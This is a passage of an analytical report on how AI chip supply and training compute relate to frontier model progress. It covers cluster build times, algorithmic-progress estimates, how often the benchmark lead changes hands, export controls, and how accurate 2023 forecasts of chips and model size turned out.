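Failures take up some of the training time. During 54 days of the Llama 3.1 run, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 25,000 chips would have 83 interruptions a week, within the range of 65 to 130 estimated for GPT-4 from BLOOM's failure rate. Meta still kept its cluster training more than 90% of the time because its engineers had automated most of the recovery.

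The time from the end of training to release fell from seven months for GPT-4 to at most 14 weeks for Llama 3.1 and 45 days for Grok 3. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' race model, but the dates come from three different companies, and only OpenAI has explained in any detail what it did with the time. By 2024, labs also had more experience in turning a trained model into an assistant. xAI released Grok 3 as a beta and said that its models were still in training.

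All of these lags leave out models that were never released. Epoch AI's list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary figure of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it, and had not released it a year later, when it launched a new line of models, Muse. Forecasters who average the lags of released models will be too optimistic about a run still in progress.

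### Colossus, the fast case

xAI built Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Nvidia reported that construction took 122 days, when systems of this size typically take many months to years, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. The existing building saved time, as did portable gas generators, which supplied power that the local grid could not yet provide.

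The 19 days end when training began on the chips then available, before the whole cluster was running. Musk announced that all 100,000 H100s were online in early September 2024, six weeks after the July start. xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, an article by the data-center contractor Introl.

xAI finished construction in early September 2024 after 122 days, so it started around the beginning of May, nineteen months after Nvidia began shipping H100s. It released Grok 3 nine and a half months after construction began. That is probably close to the shortest time in which a company could have gone from an empty building to a frontier model in 2024, and xAI had ready access to H100s. A lab that had to wait for a new building or a grid connection would have needed longer.

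Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though its exact training compute is less certain. Reaching 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP between early September and 3 January would have required 100,000 H100s to run at 44% utilization, unless the additional chips helped or the earlier weeks contributed a lot. Musk said Grok 3 used ten times the compute of Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2. Either figure is several times the compute of any model xAI's competitors are known to have trained by then, except possibly GPT-4.5.

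### Which models the chips of 2023 could affect

Google reported training PaLM 2 on TPU v4s, and Meta reported training Llama 2 on A100s. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were also trained on chips older than the H100, and Anthropic did not disclose what it used for Claude 2. Inflection-2 is the clear exception among the large models of 2023. Inflection trained it on H100s, but with about half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

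In Epoch AI's data, the new H100 already accounted for 48% of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and 63% in the second. Most of the spending a forecaster saw that spring was on a chip that none of the year's leading models is known to have been trained on.

Nvidia shipped half of its 2023 H100s after about late September. Installation and training take roughly three months each, and the steps after training took between 1.5 and 7 months in the three runs above. As a rough estimate, a typical H100 shipped in 2023 could first contribute to a model released between May and October 2024.

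Llama 3.1 405B came out in that window. Meta had described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each in March 2024, so Nvidia must have shipped many of those chips in 2023. Grok 3 also used H100s, but most of them probably shipped in 2024, since the first racks arrived that July and xAI is unlikely to have kept tens of thousands of scarce chips in storage for half a year. The 2023 boom thus mainly affected the models of 2024. It affected those of 2025 through chips still in use and the additional factory capacity it paid for.

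This conclusion relies heavily on evidence from Meta. The companies behind the strongest models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did not say which chips they trained them on. The timing of these models is consistent with training on H100s, but also with training on older chips or, in Anthropic's case, chips from Google or Amazon.

### Blackwell

Nvidia began production shipments of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in the quarter that ended in January 2025. In February 2026, 12 to 15 months later, OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex with GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 Blackwell chips. OpenAI had already listed the same racks, alongside H100s and H200s, as part of its training infrastructure when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

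By these dates, Blackwell took less time to yield a leading model than the A100 or H100 did. But OpenAI did not say how much of the training ran on Blackwell. It may have pre-trained the model on Hoppers and used Blackwell racks only for reinforcement learning. If so, the lag for a full training run on Blackwell would be longer.

The largest clusters switched to Blackwell chips more slowly. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. By then, Blackwell chips already provided almost twice as much installed computing power as Hoppers. Companies may have spread the Blackwell chips over many smaller sites, or outsiders may not have documented the newest clusters yet.

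Serving users can add another delay. A GB200 rack has over 13 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 0.64 terabytes for a server with eight H100s. A lab can design a model so large that it runs well only on the new racks, but it must then wait until cloud companies have installed enough racks to serve millions of users. Experiments may be possible with the first few thousand chips, long before there are enough for a product.

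### How often the lead changed

If rivalry intensified after 2023, one would expect labs to overtake each other more often. One way to measure this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest among them, for 98 days.

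The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that either competition has become much fiercer or GPT-4 was an outlier that took rivals unusually long to match. Both could be true. If GPT-4 was an outlier, the year from March 2023 is a poor baseline, and the fall from 352 days to seven weeks exaggerates how much competition increased.

The count is of models, not companies. A single company that released a slightly better model every seven weeks would produce the same record with no competitors at all, and OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. Grouping Epoch AI's scores by company gives much longer leads:

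| Company in the lead | Models | Start of lead | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro and successors up to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | About 200 days, to the end of June 2026 |

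Google lost the lead after about three weeks both times, too soon for OpenAI to have trained a new model from scratch in response. OpenAI had shown o3 in December 2024, three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. In February 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would make o3 part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision on 4 April, ten days after Google took the lead. He said that combining everything in GPT-5 had been harder than expected and that OpenAI wanted to be sure it had enough computing capacity to meet demand. Competition may also have been a reason, though he did not mention it.

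Many of the changes are also too small to trust. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.9 points every seven weeks, but GPT-5.5 Pro's uncertainty interval runs from 158 to 170. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the scores Epoch AI used for its count of leading models, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so the leader can change without a new release when scores are close.

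The lead kept changing in the autumn of 2026. On another index, Artificial Analysis's, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Globaia, which tracks the ECI, counts 12 times that the lead passed from one lab to another between GPT-4's release and November 2026. Since Claude 3 Opus, this has happened about once every three months, which is a better measure of rivalry than the seven-week figure.

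Anything that speeds up progress also shortens labs' leads. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and frontier scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A new technique that every lab can copy gives each lab a series of quick improvements, whether or not labs are racing.

AI tools may now have a similar effect. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, leads could stay short even if competition between the labs eased.

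## Statistical studies: how much capability extra computing power buys

If algorithms and data stay the same, ten times more training compute is worth roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. That figure follows from a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It is uncertain because labs improved their algorithms and data as they added compute, so the effects are hard to separate.

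### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, since models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method that also underlies the ECI. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

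score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

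On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

A single capability score doesn't show which tasks a model is especially good or bad at. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. Many of the benchmark scores also come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

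### Separating algorithms from compute

Algorithmic progress usually means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Despite the name, it includes better data. Ho and colleagues modelled it as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They found twelve, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The average *k* was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. At 0.55 a year, that takes eight months.

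Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). On these numbers, better algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of the yearly gain in frontier capability, and extra compute accounts for the rest.

These estimates all depend on twelve models from one company. The first two Llama generations imply algorithmic progress of 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Extra compute seems to have improved Llama 3.1 less, so more of the frontier's improvement is attributed to algorithms. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×.

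### The search for a "secret sauce"

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked whether leading labs owe their position to compute or to private methods. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. They attributed the remaining variation in scores to the individual models.

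One study of 809 models attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across all the models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even within one company, and after adjusting for release period, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times more compute to match one near the top. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute a lab would use could still badly misjudge how good the model would be.

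The frontier result comes from comparing Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of the sample, with GPT-4.5. The much stronger GPT-4 came out in the same early period as Llama 2 70B, so the comparison starts well below the real frontier. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform that much computation.

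Compute explains less of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 under more plausible estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. At 10^27.6 FLOP, compute explains more than the whole improvement. At 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could reach in 90 days, it explains about 80%, assuming the same return on compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it explains about 60%, though Epoch AI inferred that estimate from benchmark scores.

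Because they knew such estimates were weak, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on them. Compute remained the main driver at the frontier. They also left out reasoning models, which have led the field since late 2024, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With the ten excluded models included, frontier progress depended less on scale.

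### Why estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3× to 60× a year

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for algorithmic progress. After a year of progress at 3×, a lab could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 60×, it would need 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

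The low end comes from a 2024 study also led by Ho, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The high end comes from a post by Aaron Scher, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived another estimate from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives its own best guess.

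| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute behind METR's time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, progress shared by all developers | About 3.5× (converted from 7.5× over the sample) | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on the combined scale | 6× | 1–50× |
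| Epoch AI | Judgment from the literature, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Least compute that reaches a given score | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

Scher's figure is higher partly because it measures how fast others can catch up. For each level of capability, he tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it. Followers have an easier task because they know the goal is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so the 60× figure is little help in predicting when the next frontier model will arrive.

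The figure is also fragile. Scher's rates for individual capability levels range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest rate is extrapolated from only seven months of data, because models first reached that level in February 2025. Without that level, his weighted mean falls from about 60× to 25×. One commenter argued that the result depended on two unusually compute-intensive models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The commenter withdrew the claim after Scher removed both models and still got 44×, with the median unchanged at 16×.

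The estimated effect of compute depends on which models are included, even within one dataset. Among the 61 larger models from major developers in the MMLU-Pro study, ten times more compute raised scores, measured in log-odds, by about 60% as much as in the full sample. Applying the study's formula to this group gives algorithmic progress of about 11× a year instead of 3.5×.

A deeper problem is that some algorithms work better at larger scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the field's main innovations. Most changes saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and 29 times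 less to reach a harder one.

When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together make up 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of new ideas came from running these two old ideas on more chips. But the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute.

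Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, wrote in October that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his simulations of whether AI research could come to accelerate itself. For frontier models, any rate from 3× to 10× a year seems defensible.

### What a slowdown in compute would cost

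Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much later capabilities would arrive if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates. Together, the model and these trends imply that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

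The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. These stay near the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. With that slowdown, AI in the model reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they need comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves after three years, a milestone due in year 4 arrives in year 5, and one due in year 8 arrives in year 13.

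The assumption most open to dispute is that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes the possibility that AI systems do the research and speed up progress on fixed hardware. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result less. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

In a further check on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the return on compute stayed roughly constant, with some leveling off among the largest models. If that leveling off is real, delays get longer, and models that can complete week-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

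Recent history is harder to fit into the model. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that in 2024 the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to four, which is eightfold growth a year. In OpenAI's data up to 2025, compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so under the model compute should also have grown about eightfold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.1-fold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The forecast delays are therefore best read as assuming that no new technique appears, although one had just appeared.

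### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. To make one, a lab has a pre-trained model attempt many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. The finished model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, so each question takes more inference compute.

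Neither step requires a larger pre-training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index with extended reasoning and 41 without it. According to Epoch AI, the early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

In the data that Ho and colleagues used, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster who extended the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

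However, the frontier seems to have sped up shortly before the first reasoning model came out. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to frontier scores, the break came five months earlier, in April 2024, and progress went from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. The date is uncertain because few models set a new record in 2024. The same method also gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Reasoning models probably explain why the faster pace lasted, but they can't explain a break in April.

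GPT-5 is the clearest case. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher on the combined scale, as much as the frontier normally gains in a year. Achieving that improvement with GPT-4.5's algorithms would have taken about 28 times more training compute, assuming the average return on compute. OpenAI has disclosed neither model's training compute, and GPT-5's score comes from a setting that uses a lot of inference. Still, anyone in early 2025 who expected the next jump to require a larger training run would have failed to anticipate GPT-5.

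### Whether this progress needed chips too

Labs use most of their R&D compute outside the final training run. Denain and Wu point out in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that labs also use chips to run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks that training took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. A lab can therefore release a model with a smaller training run than its predecessor's while using far more chips overall.

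Experiments often have to be large to be useful. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, the large pre-training runs of 2022 and 2023 made the gains of 2024 possible.

Reasoning models also increase the compute needed to serve users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

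This is a good argument that chips matter, but it also makes them less useful for forecasting. A lab's total computing power limits how many ideas it can try, but doesn't determine which one will work or when. In mid-2024, a forecaster could have inferred from shipment figures that OpenAI would soon have several times more compute, but not that much of the next year's progress would come from reinforcement learning.

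### Chinese labs under export controls

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which have slower connections between chips, and a year later the US restricted those too. If access to chips determined how fast labs progressed, Chinese labs should have fallen steadily further behind.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. Its September 2025 model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. At 33% utilization, 5,000 H800s could complete that training run in 27 days, and Nvidia sold many times that number in 2023. Export controls fell far short of preventing a run of that size.

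The best recent measure of the gap compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. With equal algorithms and the average return on compute, a threefold disadvantage in training compute would produce a four-month gap, and a tenfold disadvantage would produce an eight-month gap. China has received about a tenth of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Chinese labs have therefore probably made up for part of their shortage through efficient training, distillation or both.

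The gap between Chinese and US labs is a weak test of whether chips matter. Under the 2022 rules, Chinese buyers could still get a chip with the H100's peak speed, and those chips stayed useful for years after the 2023 rules. Chinese labs could also rent computing power abroad, and China makes some chips of its own. Following is also easier than leading, so labs that stay four months behind with few chips might not be able to lead with the same number. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, which could be a delayed effect of the controls or ordinary variation between releases.

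### Firms with many chips that fell behind

Meta had as many H100s as Microsoft in Omdia's chart for 2023, and its Llama 3.1 was one of the largest known models of 2024. Llama 4 still disappointed many users in April 2025. A lack of chips probably wasn't the reason, since the preliminary compute figure for Behemoth, the version Meta held back, was already more than twice GPT-4's.

Meta's efficiency is a better candidate. Mertens and colleagues estimated the efficiency of nine developers on larger models, and Meta's was the lowest, though their study ends just before Llama 4. By that estimate, Meta needed about eight times as much compute as Google to reach the same score, although the figures for Google's compute are partly guesswork. No Meta model, including the Muse line that replaced Llama, led the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026.

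Google is a less clear case. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google's computing resources made everyone else look "GPU-poor". Three years later, in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, also published by SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) described a "long term failure" at Google DeepMind that was good for Google's cloud business in the short term. Two days before the second article appeared, Google had replaced DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management, and Jeff Dean, a co-lead of Gemini, left to start a company with several senior colleagues.

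Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, called this "such a superficial take". He has an interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis had changed its view quickly. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, it had called the preceding months "win after win" for Google. Less than three months after the "cooked" article, Google briefly led Artificial Analysis's index with Gemini 4 Carbon. Google lost ground for part of 2026 but was competing for the lead again by autumn.

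Google also has less computing power for its own use than it appears to, because it rents some to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* leaves that share out of its estimate for Google DeepMind. By that estimate, DeepMind had slightly less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, though the error ranges overlap. Anthropic had only slightly more computing power than Meta's lab but produced far better models.

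## Forecasts made in 2023, how they turned out, and which indicators helped

Forecasts of chip supply made in 2023 were fairly accurate. The best came within a few percent of later counts, and the worst was too low by almost half. Forecasts of how much compute a particular lab would put into a model were much less accurate, and one was off by a factor of about 250. An article from August 2023 contains both one of the best supply forecasts and a well-known inaccurate forecast of model size.

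### Google at five times GPT-4

On 28 August 2023, Patel and Nishball forecast that Google would reach five times GPT-4's total pre-training compute before the end of the year. They also saw a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024, given the data centers Google was building. They based this on Google's supply of a new chip, the TPUv5.

Copies of the article give different values for the second number. It is 20 times on SemiAnalysis's current website and in an older copy that was online by May 2024. Quantum Zeitgeist's summary of the article, *Could Google overthrow Open AI’s ChatGPT dominance with Gemini AI?*, also gives 20. But a repost of Patel and Nishball on the Lifeboat Foundation's website has 100 times, in otherwise identical text. Few people would mistype 20 as 100, so SemiAnalysis may have published the higher number first and corrected it soon afterward. The lower number is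 the fair one to score because SemiAnalysis has kept it.

With 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the forecast and the later estimates for Gemini Ultra compare as follows:

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the end of 2023 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| Gemini Ultra, lowest estimate | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Gemini Ultra, SemiAnalysis's own later figure | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| Gemini Ultra, highest estimate | 1 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 |
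| Forecast for the end of 2024 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 20 |

The first forecast was probably too high, by between a few percent and a factor of two. It could still be right, because GPT-4's compute may have been as low as 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the highest Gemini estimate 5.3 times as large. Google also had enough hardware. At 40% utilization, the 77,000 TPU v4s that The Information reported would have reached five times GPT-4's compute in 143 days. The smaller count of 57,000 would have taken about 193 days, which is long for a training run but possible.

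The forecast for 2024 is harder to score because "the path is clear" describes what Google could do. No model that Google released by the end of 2024 is known to have used close to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20 times GPT-4's training compute. Google said in December 2024 that it had trained Gemini 2.0 on its newest chip, Trillium, and that it could connect more than 100,000 Trillium chips in one network. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of these chips would need about 132 days to reach 20 times GPT-4's compute. Google therefore probably had, or nearly had, the capacity but apparently didn't use it for one model. A run at 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than four times the estimate for Grok 3.

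Sam Altman objected within hours. He wrote on X that it was incredible Google had got "that semianalysis guy" to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart", according to Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI* (2023). The remark about recruiting had some basis, since Patel and Nishball had reported that top researchers were choosing employers partly by how many GPUs they had. Patel replied that the data came from a supplier of Google and that SemiAnalysis had made the chart itself, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google’s New AI Crushes GPT-4*. Altman did not say which numbers were wrong, even when Elon Musk asked him, according to DailyAI's *Google’s Gemini is expected to outperform GPT-4*.

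Other readers made the better objection that five times the compute does not give five times the quality, and Business Insider quoted one of them. Gemini Ultra never led the ECI. GPT-4 stayed at the top until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, less than four weeks after Google released Gemini Ultra. At the average return that Ho and colleagues measured, 2.4 to 4.8 times the compute corresponds to only three to six months of frontier progress, but Gemini Ultra came out eleven months after GPT-4.

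Patel and Nishball were also wrong about OpenAI, which they underestimated. Their chart assumed that OpenAI's total number of GPUs would quadruple in two years, which they described as giving the company every benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Some of this growth came from faster chips, but even if the average chip became three times as powerful, the number of chips would have risen more than fivefold. An analyst with good data on one lab's suppliers can still misjudge the race because other labs are buying chips too.

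SemiAnalysis's later forecast about Google relied less on chips. In the summer of 2026, Kan and colleagues argued that Google lacked the conviction needed to build AI that improves itself, and that Meta and SpaceXAI would probably both surpass Google in model quality by the end of the year. Google's brief lead on one index that autumn makes the forecast look doubtful, though the deadline has not passed.

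### Forecasts of chip supply

The same August 2023 article predicted "more than 3.5 million H100s" by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's later counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 add up to 3.6 million, including H200s, so the forecast was very close for one made sixteen months ahead. The figures the Financial Times was reporting at the time added up to only 2 to 2.5 million.

Other forecasts also came close. In late 2023 the newsletter Latent Space cited a forecast that Nvidia would sell over 3 million GPUs in 2024, about three times the roughly 1 million H100s of 2023. By Epoch AI's count, sales of H100s and H200s tripled to 2.67 million, 11% below the forecast. A commenter on *2023 in AI predictions*, a list on LessWrong, expected 2 million H100s in 2024, which was 25% too low.

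These forecasters had an advantage because orders, packaging lines and memory contracts had already fixed much of the supply for 2024. Forecasts made before the boom had larger errors. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (porby, September 2022) proposed Nvidia's data-center revenue as a measure of the industry's interest in machine learning. That revenue had grown 5.8-fold in three years, to $3.8 billion a quarter. porby, a pseudonymous writer, then sketched the next three years. Production would grow fivefold, and speed would double from the A100 to the H100 and double again with the H100's successor, so the computing power sold would increase 20-fold.

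The actual increase was around 30-fold, if Nvidia's sales roughly followed Epoch AI's growth rates for 2023 and after. Revenue grew much faster than porby assumed, reaching $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, 13.5 times the 2022 figure. So a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2022 would have expected a lot of growth but still underestimated it.

Revenue was also an imprecise guide to the number of chips. By dividing Nvidia's data-center revenue by $12,500 per A100, porby estimated that the company was producing at least 3,000 A100s a day. Epoch AI's counts for 2022 imply about 2,200 a day. The revenue includes networking and other products, which probably explains most of the difference.

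One of porby's forecasts, that each of the largest cloud companies would have the equivalent of 10 million to 200 million A100s within five years, is still open. That range is about 3 million to 64 million H100-equivalents by September 2027. All chip makers together had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a company could easily reach the bottom of the range, but reaching the top would require it to own about three times that total.

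porby also explained why a jump in chip sales is only weak evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Sales could rise after an impressive model simply because buyers are catching up with a new use, and then flatten. But sustained growth is more likely if powerful AI is close, because the early products would already pay. Suppose that sustained growth has a probability of 80% if powerful AI is near and 40% if it is far away. Someone who started at 20% for "near" should then move to 33%. That is a real change, but many people in 2023 moved by far more than this on the same evidence.

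### Forecasts of model size

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection, said that within three years labs would be training models 1,000 times larger than those of the time. He said Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

Anyone who knew how many chips Inflection was planning to install could have checked the second claim at the time. If all 22,000 of the H100s had run for the full 18 months at 33% utilization, they would have performed

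22,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × (547 × 86,400) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or 16 times GPT-4's training compute. With 8-bit arithmetic it might have been 32 times. Inflection said in March 2024 that it had trained its last big model, Inflection-2.5, with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Later that month Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff. The forecast was too high by a factor of 250, and even with no setbacks at all the hardware would have limited Inflection to a third of it at most.

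The 1,000-fold claim was almost certainly wrong as well. A 95-day run of that size would have needed about 7.8 million H100s, or about 3.9 million with 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI had the largest estimated fleet of any lab, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would have had about 3.5 million by the middle of 2026, and it needed many of them to serve users.

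Anthropic's forecast involved less compute and was vaguer about capability. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. The company expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months and to need about 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 had already used twice that much compute, so Anthropic presumably had earlier models in mind or did not know GPT-4's size.

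Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus eleven months after the report, and it took the lead on the ECI. No accepted scale measures capability in multiples, so nobody can say whether it was ten times as capable. The document made a clearer forecast about rivalry, which was that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. The lead has continued to pass between labs about once every three months. The "later cycles" have barely begun, but by November 2026 there was no sign of a leader that others couldn't catch.

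### Compute in the November 2023 dialogue

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, compared their views of when AI could do nearly all remote work. Their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively. They disagreed much less about compute than those numbers suggest.

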